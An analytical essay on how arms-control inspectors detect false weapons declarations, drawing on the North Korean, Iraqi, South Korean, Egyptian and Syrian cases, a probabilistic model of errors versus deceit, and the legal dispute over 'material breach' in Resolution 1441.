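A second set of tests compared the isotopes, or different forms, of plutonium in the product and the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, their plutonium would have contained the same share of plutonium-240. The shares differed, which implied that the plant had processed other rods too. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to "two gloves which don't match", meaning that there should be more plutonium and more waste somewhere. The IAEA also calculated that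 the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea said, and would therefore have contained more plutonium.

North Korea said that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It produced few operating records to support either claim. Albright reported that some American and IAEA officials thought these answers could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the results from the glove boxes, the cabinets where workers handled the finished plutonium. Old waste in a storage tank does not explain why those cabinets contained plutonium of several ages.

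The waste was the obvious place to look next. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely stores at Yongbyon. One had the distinctive layout of a waste site next to a Soviet-supplied research reactor, much like one outside Baghdad. Somebody later covered it with earth and planted trees. The other was a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, with trenches running towards the laboratory, and later ones showed earth banked up around the lower storey. When IAEA officials visited this building in September 1992, before they had seen the pictures, their hosts told them it had a single storey, and the officials saw only military equipment.

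Blix first asked for an informal return visit, because the IAEA had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site and such a demand would be more dramatic. North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. After two more months of talks, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. He relied on Article 73 of the safeguards agreement, which allows such an inspection when the information a state has provided is not adequate for the IAEA to do its job. The laboratory results had not settled how much plutonium existed, but they showed that North Korea's information was inadequate.

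The Board of Governors backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal shortly before it would have taken effect.

That finding rested on narrower grounds than false reporting. In the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix listed the articles that North Korea was breaking, and all of them concerned cooperation and access. The Board did not formally find that the initial report was false, and it didn't have to, because North Korea had refused the inspection in writing. The suspect declaration led to a lawful request for inspection, and North Korea's refusal was easier to prove than either a false declaration or a bomb programme.

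The samples made it very likely that the plant had separated plutonium more than once, which would mean the declared history was wrong. They could not show how much it had separated, because a gram and a kilogram of plutonium from the same fuel, purified on the same day, leave residue with identical ratios. According to Albright, inspectors considered two explanations. The extra plutonium could have come from the research reactor, in which case it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, or from additional rods out of the newer reactor, in which case it could be several kilograms.

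The main uncertainty in Albright's estimate was how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor. The isotopes in the samples indicated that each tonne of fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, but the number of tonnes was close to guesswork. The reactor had shut down for around 70 days in 1989, perhaps long enough to unload half of its fuel (25 tonnes) or all of it (50 tonnes). That fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, from which Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He was calculating what North Korea could have done, and no inspector had measured these amounts.

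North Korea removed the best remaining evidence in the spring of 1994, when it unloaded the reactor. The IAEA wanted a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, to test the claim that nearly all the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea offered samples only after it had moved the rods to a storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core they came from. Blix had warned in a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the chance to select rods would be gone "within days", and it was gone by 2 June.

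### Iraq's growth media

The inspectors' best evidence in Iraq was paperwork about nutrients for growing bacteria. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare all its biological weapons and related materials. Iraq denied having any and admitted only to a small military research programme. In March 1995 it still declared that ten people had done this work and had stopped in the autumn of 1990.

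Inspectors suspected Al Hakam, which Iraq called an animal feed plant, but the samples were clean. In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM therefore reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media (nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria) Iraq had acquired. UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. In December it wrote to several governments for sales records. The news agency JTA reported that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq 10 tons of media in the 1980s.

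UNSCOM set out the figures in its April 1995 report to the Security Council. In 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. Iraq said they were for hospital laboratories, but by its own declarations its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, while the manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years.

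Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 unexplained. Genuine hospital use could hardly have closed the gap. Even if hospitals had drawn everything they used from 1987 to 1994 from this one purchase, they would have consumed at most 1.6 tonnes, and the balance would read

> 0 + 39 − 1.6 − 22 = 15.4 tonnes unaccounted for

The calculation favours Iraq by setting the opening stock at zero and leaving out further purchases that UNSCOM believed Iraq had made in 1989 and 1990. In a large plutonium plant, a 1% error can hide a bomb's worth of material. Here about two-fifths of the purchase was missing, which no plausible error in weighing drums could explain. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarises slightly larger totals from Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector, for all imports before 1991: 42 tonnes, of which 22 were found and 20 were missing.

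The details of the purchase, like the total, undermined Iraq's account. Opened media spoil quickly, so hospitals buy them in packages of 1 kilogram or less, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order lacked the varieties hospitals use most, and those it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the distribution records. This account implied that no hospital in a region without riots, such as Baghdad, had received any. Iraq also hadn't sent the looted hospitals replacements, although it had tonnes of the same media in storage. It produced documents to show that a health ministry warehouse had received the media, then admitted that it had "recreated" the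 documents.

None of this proved that Iraq had made a weapon, so UNSCOM told the Security Council only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to make biological agents. In June it said in a United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) that more documents from other governments supported this conclusion, and that Iraq was refusing to discuss the subject.

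On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to UNSCOM's chairman that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied having put any agent into weapons. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan five weeks after this admission, although popular accounts often credit him with the discovery. His defection did prompt Iraq to disclose more. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, as UNSCOM reported in another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October.

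The missing media were probably not the only reason for the July admission. UNMOVIC attributed it to pressure from inspectors, including their work on the material balance. But Iraq also wanted sanctions lifted, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had said in May that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting them looked good. UNSCOM's figures had made Iraq's old story useless in bargaining for that.

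As in North Korea, inspectors could not establish the total produced. UNSCOM judged that the growth media Iraq had consumed could have yielded far more agent than Iraq declared (United Nations, 1996). In 1999 it still had no firm basis for a biological material balance (United Nations, 1999). A gap in the accounts also did not show that Iraq still had hidden weapons. UNMOVIC later found some evidence that Iraq had made more agent than it declared, but judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed all of its bulk agent in 1991.

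### Something definite to contradict

Both governments had declared specific details. North Korea declared one separation, in one year, from one batch of rods. If it had reported only "experimental work in recent years", three americium dates would not have contradicted its declaration. UNSCOM complained that Iraq's figures for hospital use were imprecise and kept changing, but even a rough ceiling of 200 kilograms a year was precise enough to compare with 39 tonnes.

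When a state explained away a discrepancy, its explanation gave inspectors another statement to check. After UNSCOM showed that Iraq had bought four machines for filling containers, Iraq replied that bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak, its declared research site. But Iraq had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none there. North Korea's claim about old waste likewise gave the IAEA a reason to ask for the waste.

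A state can also learn from the inspectors' figures. Once UNSCOM had told Iraq how much growth medium was missing, Iraq could write a history that accounted for that amount. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had done this in the draft declaration it prepared in July 1995, whose figures for agent production and media consumption seemed designed to match the missing amount. Inspectors advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq submitted much the same account on 4 August as its full, final and complete disclosure, and withdrew it 13 days later.

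## Telling an honest error from a deception

Inspectors who find a discrepancy don't yet know whether anyone lied. Iraq's missing growth media did turn out to be part of a hidden weapons programme, but many discrepancies have more ordinary causes, such as a clerk copying a figure wrongly, a laboratory losing its records, or a scientist running an unauthorised experiment and telling nobody.

### What one discrepancy is worth

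Suppose 5% of the states in a treaty are cheats, meaning that they deliberately hide something they have to declare. Inspectors find a discrepancy at 60% of the cheats and at 20% of the honest states. Among 1,000 such states there would be 50 cheats, 30 of them with a discrepancy, and 950 honest states, 190 of them with a discrepancy. The chance that a state with a discrepancy is a cheat is therefore

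> 30 / (30 + 190) ≈ 14%

The discrepancy nearly triples the probability that the state is cheating, but an inspector who accused every state with a discrepancy like this would be wrong about six times in seven. Cheats are rare, so most discrepancies come from honest states, even though a cheating state is more likely to have one. The same would hold for ambiguous findings at data centres under an AI treaty.

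Working with odds makes it easier to add more evidence. The starting odds are 50 cheats to 950 honest states, or 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the first number by the ratio of how often cheats produce it to how often honest states do. For a discrepancy, that ratio is 60/20, or 3, which gives odds of 3 to 19.

Suppose also that, among states with a discrepancy, 50% of cheats and 10% of honest states refuse to explain it, so cheats are 5 times as likely to refuse. Suppose too that 20% of cheats and 70% of honest states give an explanation that survives checking, so cheats are 2/7 as likely to give one.

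| What inspectors have found | Odds | Chance that the state is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 0.5 to 19 | 3% |
| One discrepancy, with an explanation that survives checking | 0.86 to 19 | 4% |
| One discrepancy | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent discrepancies | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| One discrepancy and a refusal to explain it | 15 to 19 | 44% |
| Two independent discrepancies and a refusal | 45 to 19 | 70% |

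A second discrepancy is much weaker evidence of cheating if it isn't independent of the first. One faulty scale can cause a discrepancy every year, even in an honest state. Suppose a second discrepancy turns up in 60% of the cheating states that already had one, and in 50% of the honest states that did. Finding one then raises the probability that a state is cheating only from 14% to 16%.

The conclusion also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. If inspectors already put the chance at 30% because of a state's past conduct, a single discrepancy raises it to 56%, which would satisfy the balance of probabilities. Inspectors can therefore reason correctly and still reach different conclusions about two states from identical evidence, which will look like a double standard to the state with the worse record.

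### The usual order of response

Inspectors normally begin by asking the state for clarification. The state may answer with an explanation, a corrected declaration or both. The inspectors then test the answer with a focused inspection, such as sampling one building or interviewing the people who worked there. If serious doubts remain, the treaty's governing body can make a formal finding. Treaties rarely impose this exact order, and a governing body can skip a step when a state blocks it, as North Korea did.

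The polite early steps also produce evidence. An honest state and a cheat may file the same wrong number, but they are less likely to react the same way when asked about it.

In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson points out that the last step in the nuclear system requires two judgements, first by the inspectors and then by the Board. Carlson thinks inspectors should report serious breaches even when they are undecided, so that the Board at least knows about them.

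This arrangement can become circular. Inspectors who find one undeclared activity need to know whether there are others, and ordinary inspection rights may not be enough to find out. They may need the Board to grant them more access, but the Board may be reluctant to do so before it has made a finding, and it wants more evidence before making one. Because other activities may remain undeclared, Carlson argues, a state does not remedy non-compliance just by declaring what inspectors have already found. Restoring confidence may take years of further checks.

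### Signs of deceit

No single sign separates an error from a deception. Carlson suggests looking for deliberate falsehoods and attempts at concealment, and at whether the material or activity could contribute to a weapon. He also asks whether the breaches form a pattern and whether the state has obstructed inspectors. With size and the speed of correction added, the main signs are these:

| Sign | Suggests an error | Suggests deceit | Why it may mislead |
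|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few grams | Enough for a weapon, or a plant that could make enough | Early weapons research also uses small amounts |
| Pattern | Mistakes in both directions | Omissions that all hide the same kind of work | One badly run office can repeat a mistake for years |
| Concealment | Open records, equipment still in place | False papers, cleaned rooms, refused visits | States also protect commercial and military secrets |
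| Who gains | The mistake helps nobody | The omission protects work useful for a weapon | Civilian nuclear research often has military uses |
| Speed of correction | The state reports the mistake before anyone asks | The state admits only what inspectors can already prove | Searching old archives takes time |

### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea's case shows how these signs can conflict. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier. The government made the admission along with its first declaration under an additional protocol that had recently come into force.

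The scientists produced only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). Its enrichment averaged 10.2%, so it held about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. But the peak enrichment was 77%, far above what ordinary power reactors use. The natural uranium came from a batch of about 154 kilograms of metal that the institute had made in the 1980s, which South Korea had also failed to report.

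Scientists had also separated plutonium. In 1981 they irradiated a bundle of rods containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul, and they dissolved it the following spring. South Korea estimated that the whole bundle contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and that the solution the scientists obtained held under 40 milligrams.

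South Korean officials said the scientists had done all this without the government's knowledge or authorisation. They said only the institute's president had approved the laser work, as part of a broader project on separating isotopes of other elements. They attributed the plutonium experiment solely to the scientific interest of those involved.

The reports are harder to explain as honest mistakes. A South Korean report dated 31 May 1982 still listed the bundle as being in the reactor core, although the scientists had dissolved it in April and May. Somebody at the laboratory must have known that it was no longer there. In 1983 South Korea told the IAEA that it had discarded the bundle and described it as unirradiated, even though it had earlier reported the irradiation.

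South Korea also did not correct the record quickly. IAEA inspectors found two suspicious particles in samples from the Seoul site in November 1997. The sampling technique was fairly new, so they treated the result with caution. They raised it with South Korea in December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the first results.

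In December 2002 and April 2003, South Korea also refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre. The visits were voluntary, so it could lawfully refuse. But when it let inspectors in the following year, it barred them from taking samples and still said that its laser programme used no nuclear material.

On 26 November 2004 the IAEA Board said that South Korea's failure to report the experiments was "of serious concern", but it did not find the country in non-compliance. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the chair noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had corrected its reports and cooperated actively.

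The Board treated Egypt the same way in 2005. According to Carlson, Egypt used only very small quantities of uranium and thorium in its unreported experiments and separated no plutonium or uranium-233, the weapon-usable material produced from thorium.

Critics saw favouritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts South Korea's "free pass" with the treatment of Iran. It cites a Washington Post story that South Korean officials had pressed the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to leave the enrichment out of his report and had threatened his re-election. Any such pressure failed, since the report gives the enrichment levels in full.

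Goldschmidt considers both cases less worrying than Iran's but still significant. In a separate article on Egypt, Goldschmidt (2009) complains that the IAEA wrote so little about the matter in its later annual reports that readers could wrongly think the agency had resolved it.

Carlson defends the Board by comparing South Korea and Egypt with the five countries it had found in non-compliance by 2009. All five had nuclear programmes with actual, planned or possible weapons-related elements, and all intended to produce fissile material on a larger scale. In Carlson's assessment, neither was true of South Korea or Egypt. He rejects Goldschmidt's approach as too rigid and denies that a Board which exercises judgement is necessarily acting politically. But he concedes that the Board delayed a finding against Iran for years, partly because governments feared that Iran would stop cooperating or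 leave the NPT.

Carlson's comparison records no obstruction by South Korea, which is fair for the months after August 2004 but leaves out the earlier denials. The small quantities and the lack of any plan to expand support the Board's decision not to treat South Korea as a state building a bomb, but they don't show that the false reports were innocent mistakes.

Lawyers also disagree about which treaty a false nuclear report breaks. Carlson holds that non-compliance with a safeguards agreement violates Article III of the NPT, which requires states to accept safeguards. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) argues that Article III only requires a state to conclude such an agreement, so later breaches are a matter between the state and the IAEA. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2009), Acton wanted governments to agree that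 safeguards violations are NPT violations, which might help the Security Council respond faster.

### Syria's chemical declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that dispute because the duty to declare is in the treaty itself. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 facilities were destroyed, as were the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014. The declaration was therefore partly true and led to real disarmament.

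In April 2014 the OPCW sent experts to check whether Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete, and they began by showing Syrian officials the criteria they would use, according to the OPCW (2023). This group, later called the Declaration Assessment Team, and its successor raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

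Syria had amended its account 17 times by September 2021 as a result of discoveries by investigators, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, reports 20 amendments by October 2024. One late correction could be honest, but 20 over a decade, many of them prompted by inspectors, suggest that Syria was admitting only what it could no longer deny.

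Other evidence suggested the same conclusion. The OPCW (2024) reported that samples the team took at two declared sites between 2020 and 2023 contained unexpected chemicals. In 2021 Syria announced that Israeli missiles had hit an underground site that inspectors still had questions about, and had destroyed two gas cylinders that were important evidence. Al-Bab reported that Syria had not answered three OPCW letters asking about the damage. Israel did bomb Syria in those years, so the claim was not absurd, but Syria could have cleared up much of the doubt by replying.

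In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference of all member states suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote, a penalty no member had received before. The suspension concerned Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons as well as its incomplete reports, so it does not show that members would have imposed the same penalty for false reporting alone.

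Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its successor let OPCW teams visit undeclared sites and interview former weapons experts, and handed over boxes of documents. The OPCW had information on more than 100 possible locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 and thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

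That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026), some of the bombs matched the kind used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets included the type fired at Ghouta. Abdulghany, a Syrian human rights advocate, adds that the teams recovered hexamine, a stabilising chemical that earlier investigators had linked to the Syrian government's sarin, as well as ingredients for sarin itself.

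The new government has since reported another production facility, another chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In August OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time in a decade that they had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. By October Syria had given the OPCW a large number of documents, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (2026). In late November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, cited "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

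Syria regained its rights before completing all three measures that the 2021 decision had set as a condition. In late May 2026 it had completed none of them, but in November 2025 the member states had authorised the Executive Council to take partial progress into account. Taha (2026) reported in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, citing a "change in circumstances".

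The discoveries confirm the inspectors' main suspicion, that the declaration left out weapons and at least one place that made them. They also make an innocent explanation very unlikely. Officials might forget one depot during a civil war, but they are much less likely to have overlooked munitions, nerve-agent ingredients and a production facility, and then answered a decade of questions without finding any of them. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the finds confirmed what the OPCW had assessed since 2014, that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors.

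Whether Syria hid large stocks is still unresolved. The dozens of munitions found, many of them empty, do not account for the quantities behind the 19 issues. A matching bomb supports the case that government forces carried out the 2017 attacks, but it does not show who ordered them. Russia objected in the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government wants relief from sanctions and so stands to gain from exposing its predecessor, but OPCW inspectors examined the weapons themselves.

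Some evidence of Syria's chemical weapons may never turn up. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical stores, and 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo under the new government, which opened an investigation. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts his country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration. If he is right, an honest government will have to submit a declaration that it knows may be incomplete.

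### Should a breach require intent?

Acton (2009) argues in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that the IAEA gives weight to states' intentions even though its investigators do not and cannot assess them. Acton thinks this leads to endless arguments about ambiguous activities and makes decisive action less likely.

"Intent" can also mean several things. The South Korean scientists who dissolved the fuel knew what they had done, but the ministers may not have, and perhaps nobody wanted a bomb. If a treaty makes intent part of the breach without specifying whose intent counts and what they must have intended, a government can admit the omission and still dispute the intent.

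Leaving intent out has its own cost, which the 1,000 imaginary states make visible. The table shows how many states would face a formal finding under three rules:

| Evidence required for a finding | Cheats caught, out of 50 | Honest states caught, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One discrepancy | 30 | 190 |
| One discrepancy and a refusal to explain it | 15 | 19 |
| Two independent discrepancies and a refusal | 9 | About 4 |

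Under the loosest rule, most cheats face a finding, but so do 190 honest states, so a cheat can claim that it too just made a filing error. This is Carlson's worry about trivialising non-compliance. Under the strictest rule, a finding is a serious accusation and usually correct, but 41 of the 50 cheats escape it. A cheat can also avoid a finding under the two stricter rules by offering a plausible story instead of refusing to answer.

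Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would also discourage states from correcting them. South Korea reported its laser experiments itself, and other governments were watching how it was treated. A government that has lied for years, as Iraq had, has even more to fear from correcting the record.

The model clause for the imaginary poison ban counts every false declaration as a breach but only some as material. A treaty could also make materiality depend on conduct that inspectors can document, such as forged papers or false answers, so they would not have to establish what a minister was thinking. Under that approach, the Board would have given less weight to South Korea's 0.7 grams of plutonium and more to the report that listed a dissolved fuel bundle as being in a reactor core.

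## Iraq: is a false declaration a serious breach by itself?

In April 1991 the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear-weapons material and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. Late in June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots to keep the inspectors back. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been working on three methods of enrichment.

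The Council responded on 15 August with Resolution 707. It condemned Iraq's "serious violation" of its disarmament duties and of its promise to cooperate with inspectors, called this a material breach of Resolution 687, and demanded full, final and complete disclosure. According to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, this was the first resolution to use the term "material breach" about Iraq. The false declarations were a large part of the complaint, but Iraq had also obstructed the inspectors, so the Council did not have to decide whether the declarations alone were a material breach.

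For Iraq, a material breach could lead to air strikes as well as the usual treaty remedies. Resolution 678 of November 1990 had authorised states to use force, and the ceasefire suspended that authority. In 1992 the UN's Legal Counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, advised that a violation could revive the authority if the Security Council agreed that the violation had occurred and considered it serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. He added that individual governments must never make that judgement themselves. In January 1993, American, British and French forces attacked Iraq days after the Council had warned it of serious consequences.

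In November 2002 the British Foreign Office reviewed seven occasions since 1991 when the Council had found Iraq in material breach. The Council had apparently acted when it was convinced that Iraq would seriously impede the inspectors. These findings were a good precedent for treating obstruction as a material breach, but a weaker one for treating a false report that way.

### Resolution 1441

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In September 2002 the US government, then considering war, wanted a new UN Security Council resolution requiring Iraq to declare all its weapons very quickly. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002* records that Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, called this "a bad idea". He expected Saddam Hussein to reply with a "massively detailed document" that would divide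 the Council and gain time.

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November, and the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq was still in material breach of its earlier obligations, and in paragraph 2 it gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Paragraph 3 gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". The declaration had to cover all Iraq's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on missiles, the precise location of any weapons, and the chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that Iraq described as peaceful.

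In paragraph 4, the Council decided that "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully in" carrying out the resolution "shall constitute a further material breach". Any such breach would be reported to the Council "for assessment".

Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, a day early. It ran to about 12,000 pages in English, Arabic and Russian. Roughly 7,000 of them dealt with missiles, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), and much of the rest repeated what Iraq had told inspectors in the 1990s. The declaration's central claim was that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had run no banned programmes since 1991.

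### One word in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 has two possible readings. Under one, Iraq would commit a further material breach only if it both lied in its declaration and failed to cooperate. Under the other, either would be enough. The ambiguity comes from the word "and", which can join things that produce a result only together, as in "flour and water make dough", or things that each fit the description alone, as in "theft and arson are crimes".

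The US Justice Department chose the second reading on the day Iraq delivered its declaration. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), written for the vice president's lawyer, John Yoo concluded that false statements or omissions would be a further material breach by themselves. Yoo cited American cases in which judges had read "and" as "or" in statutes, contracts and wills. Yoo's main argument was that requiring both conditions would produce absurd results:

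- Iraq could file an honest declaration and then bar the inspectors, or even attack them.
- Iraq could disclose its weapons programmes in full, refuse to disarm and redouble its efforts.
- Iraq could cooperate fully with inspectors but disclose nothing about its weapons programmes.

In none of these cases would Iraq commit a further material breach, which is plainly not what the Council wanted.

But in the first two cases Iraq's declaration is honest, so they show only that defying the inspectors, or refusing to disarm, must be enough alone. Only the third case concerns a bad declaration, and it is an extreme one, since a government that discloses nothing has withheld much more than the existence of one warehouse. That case supports the conclusion that a grave omission is enough, but it doesn't help settle whether a small one is.

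The table compares three possible readings.

| What Iraq does | Both conditions needed | Either is enough, however minor | Either is enough, if serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files an honest declaration and bars inspectors | No material breach | Material breach | Material breach |
| Omits a hidden arsenal but opens every door | No material breach | Material breach | Material breach |
| Omits one old invoice but opens every door | No material breach | Material breach | No material breach |
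| Files an honest declaration and delays inspectors for an hour | No material breach | Material breach | No material breach |

Yoo's cases are good reasons to reject the reading that needs both conditions. They give no reason to prefer "however minor" to "if serious".

The strict reading has another problem that Yoo did not raise. Paragraph 3 required a full and accurate declaration, so any omission was already a failure to comply with the resolution. A single omission would therefore meet both conditions in paragraph 4. To avoid this, a lawyer has to add words that aren't in the resolution, as Straw did with "in other respects". He told the House of Commons on 25 November that a false statement or omission could be reported as a material breach "together with a failure to comply in other respects".

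For the "however minor" reading, Yoo relied on the UN's press release, in which "any" false statement or omission would be a further material breach. The release is a summary for journalists and is marked as not an official record. The Council's text has "false statements or omissions" without the word "any". Yoo noted that nobody had asked what counts as a false statement or omission, and he did not address the question. His office had not seen Iraq's declaration. Even if his reading of "and" is right, he did not show that a minor omission, such as a missing invoice, was a material breach.

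The Office of Legal Counsel had already advised that Iraq's earlier violations entitled the United States to use force and that the president could decide whether a material breach had occurred. On that view, the United States hardly needed a false declaration to justify war legally, though one would add to the political case.

### What the negotiators said

Shortly before the vote, the US ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, told the other permanent members of the Council that an omission in the declaration "on its own would not constitute a material breach", according to a British telegram that the Iraq Inquiry quotes. This is close to the strict reading. Yoo, writing for the same government, said that nothing in the history of the negotiations supported that reading, but the meeting was private and he may not have known about it.

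In October Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, had told the Council that a false declaration would not by itself be a *casus belli*, a ground for war. This was narrower than an assurance that it would not be a material breach, because a material breach might lead only to a meeting of the Council.

Other remarks favoured the American reading. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, complained that 30 days was too short for a declaration that included civilian chemical and biological work. He said this mattered because omissions could trigger a material breach. On 7 November Straw told MPs that "False statements or omissions or failure to comply" would amount to a material breach, using "or" where the resolution has "and". Less than three weeks later, he told them that false statements or omissions and failure to comply went together. Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security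 adviser, had listed the wording with "and" among the essential American demands.

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the negotiators had deliberately left it unclear how much non-compliance would be a material breach, and who would decide. France had proposed that Iraq's conduct would be a material breach "when assessed by the Security Council". It accepted a weaker American phrase, under which the breach would be reported to the Council for assessment. After the vote, France's ambassador said the Council would evaluate how serious any violation was. Ireland's ambassador said his country expected the Council to apply the treaty-law definition of a material breach. Negroponte said the resolution would not stop any state from enforcing UN demands itself if the Council failed to act.

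Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, found the compromise hard to interpret. He asked officials what the Council could be assessing other than whether a breach was serious enough to justify force.

### The British test

The Foreign Office started from the treaty definition. On 6 December it advised that a material breach could not be a minor violation, and had to violate a provision essential to the purpose of the 1991 ceasefire. A few days later it added that an omission in the declaration would not "by itself" be a material breach. It accepted that an omission might become one if inspectors found something important that Iraq had left out, such as undeclared weapons material or a receipt for uranium concentrate that Iraq could not explain. A pattern of smaller incidents might also be enough if it showed that Iraq was refusing to cooperate rather than being merely inefficient or confused.

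This test is closer to the text and the negotiations than the "however minor" reading, and it allows for the errors that a 12,000-page document must contain. But it makes a duty to declare much less useful. If inspectors find a hidden store of nerve agent, Iraq has broken the ban on possessing it, and nobody needs the false declaration to prove a serious breach. The declaration would still help rule out the excuse that Iraq had been about to hand the weapons over. It would matter most when inspectors could show that Iraq had concealed something important but could not find the weapons.

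British ministers did not apply the test consistently. Prime Minister Tony Blair told Hans Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, that a false declaration would be a material breach, and Blix agreed. On 26 November Blair told Bush that the first significant undeclared item inspectors found would be a material breach and the trigger for military action. In December, however, Straw told the cabinet that a false statement was not a material breach but could be "a contributing factor".

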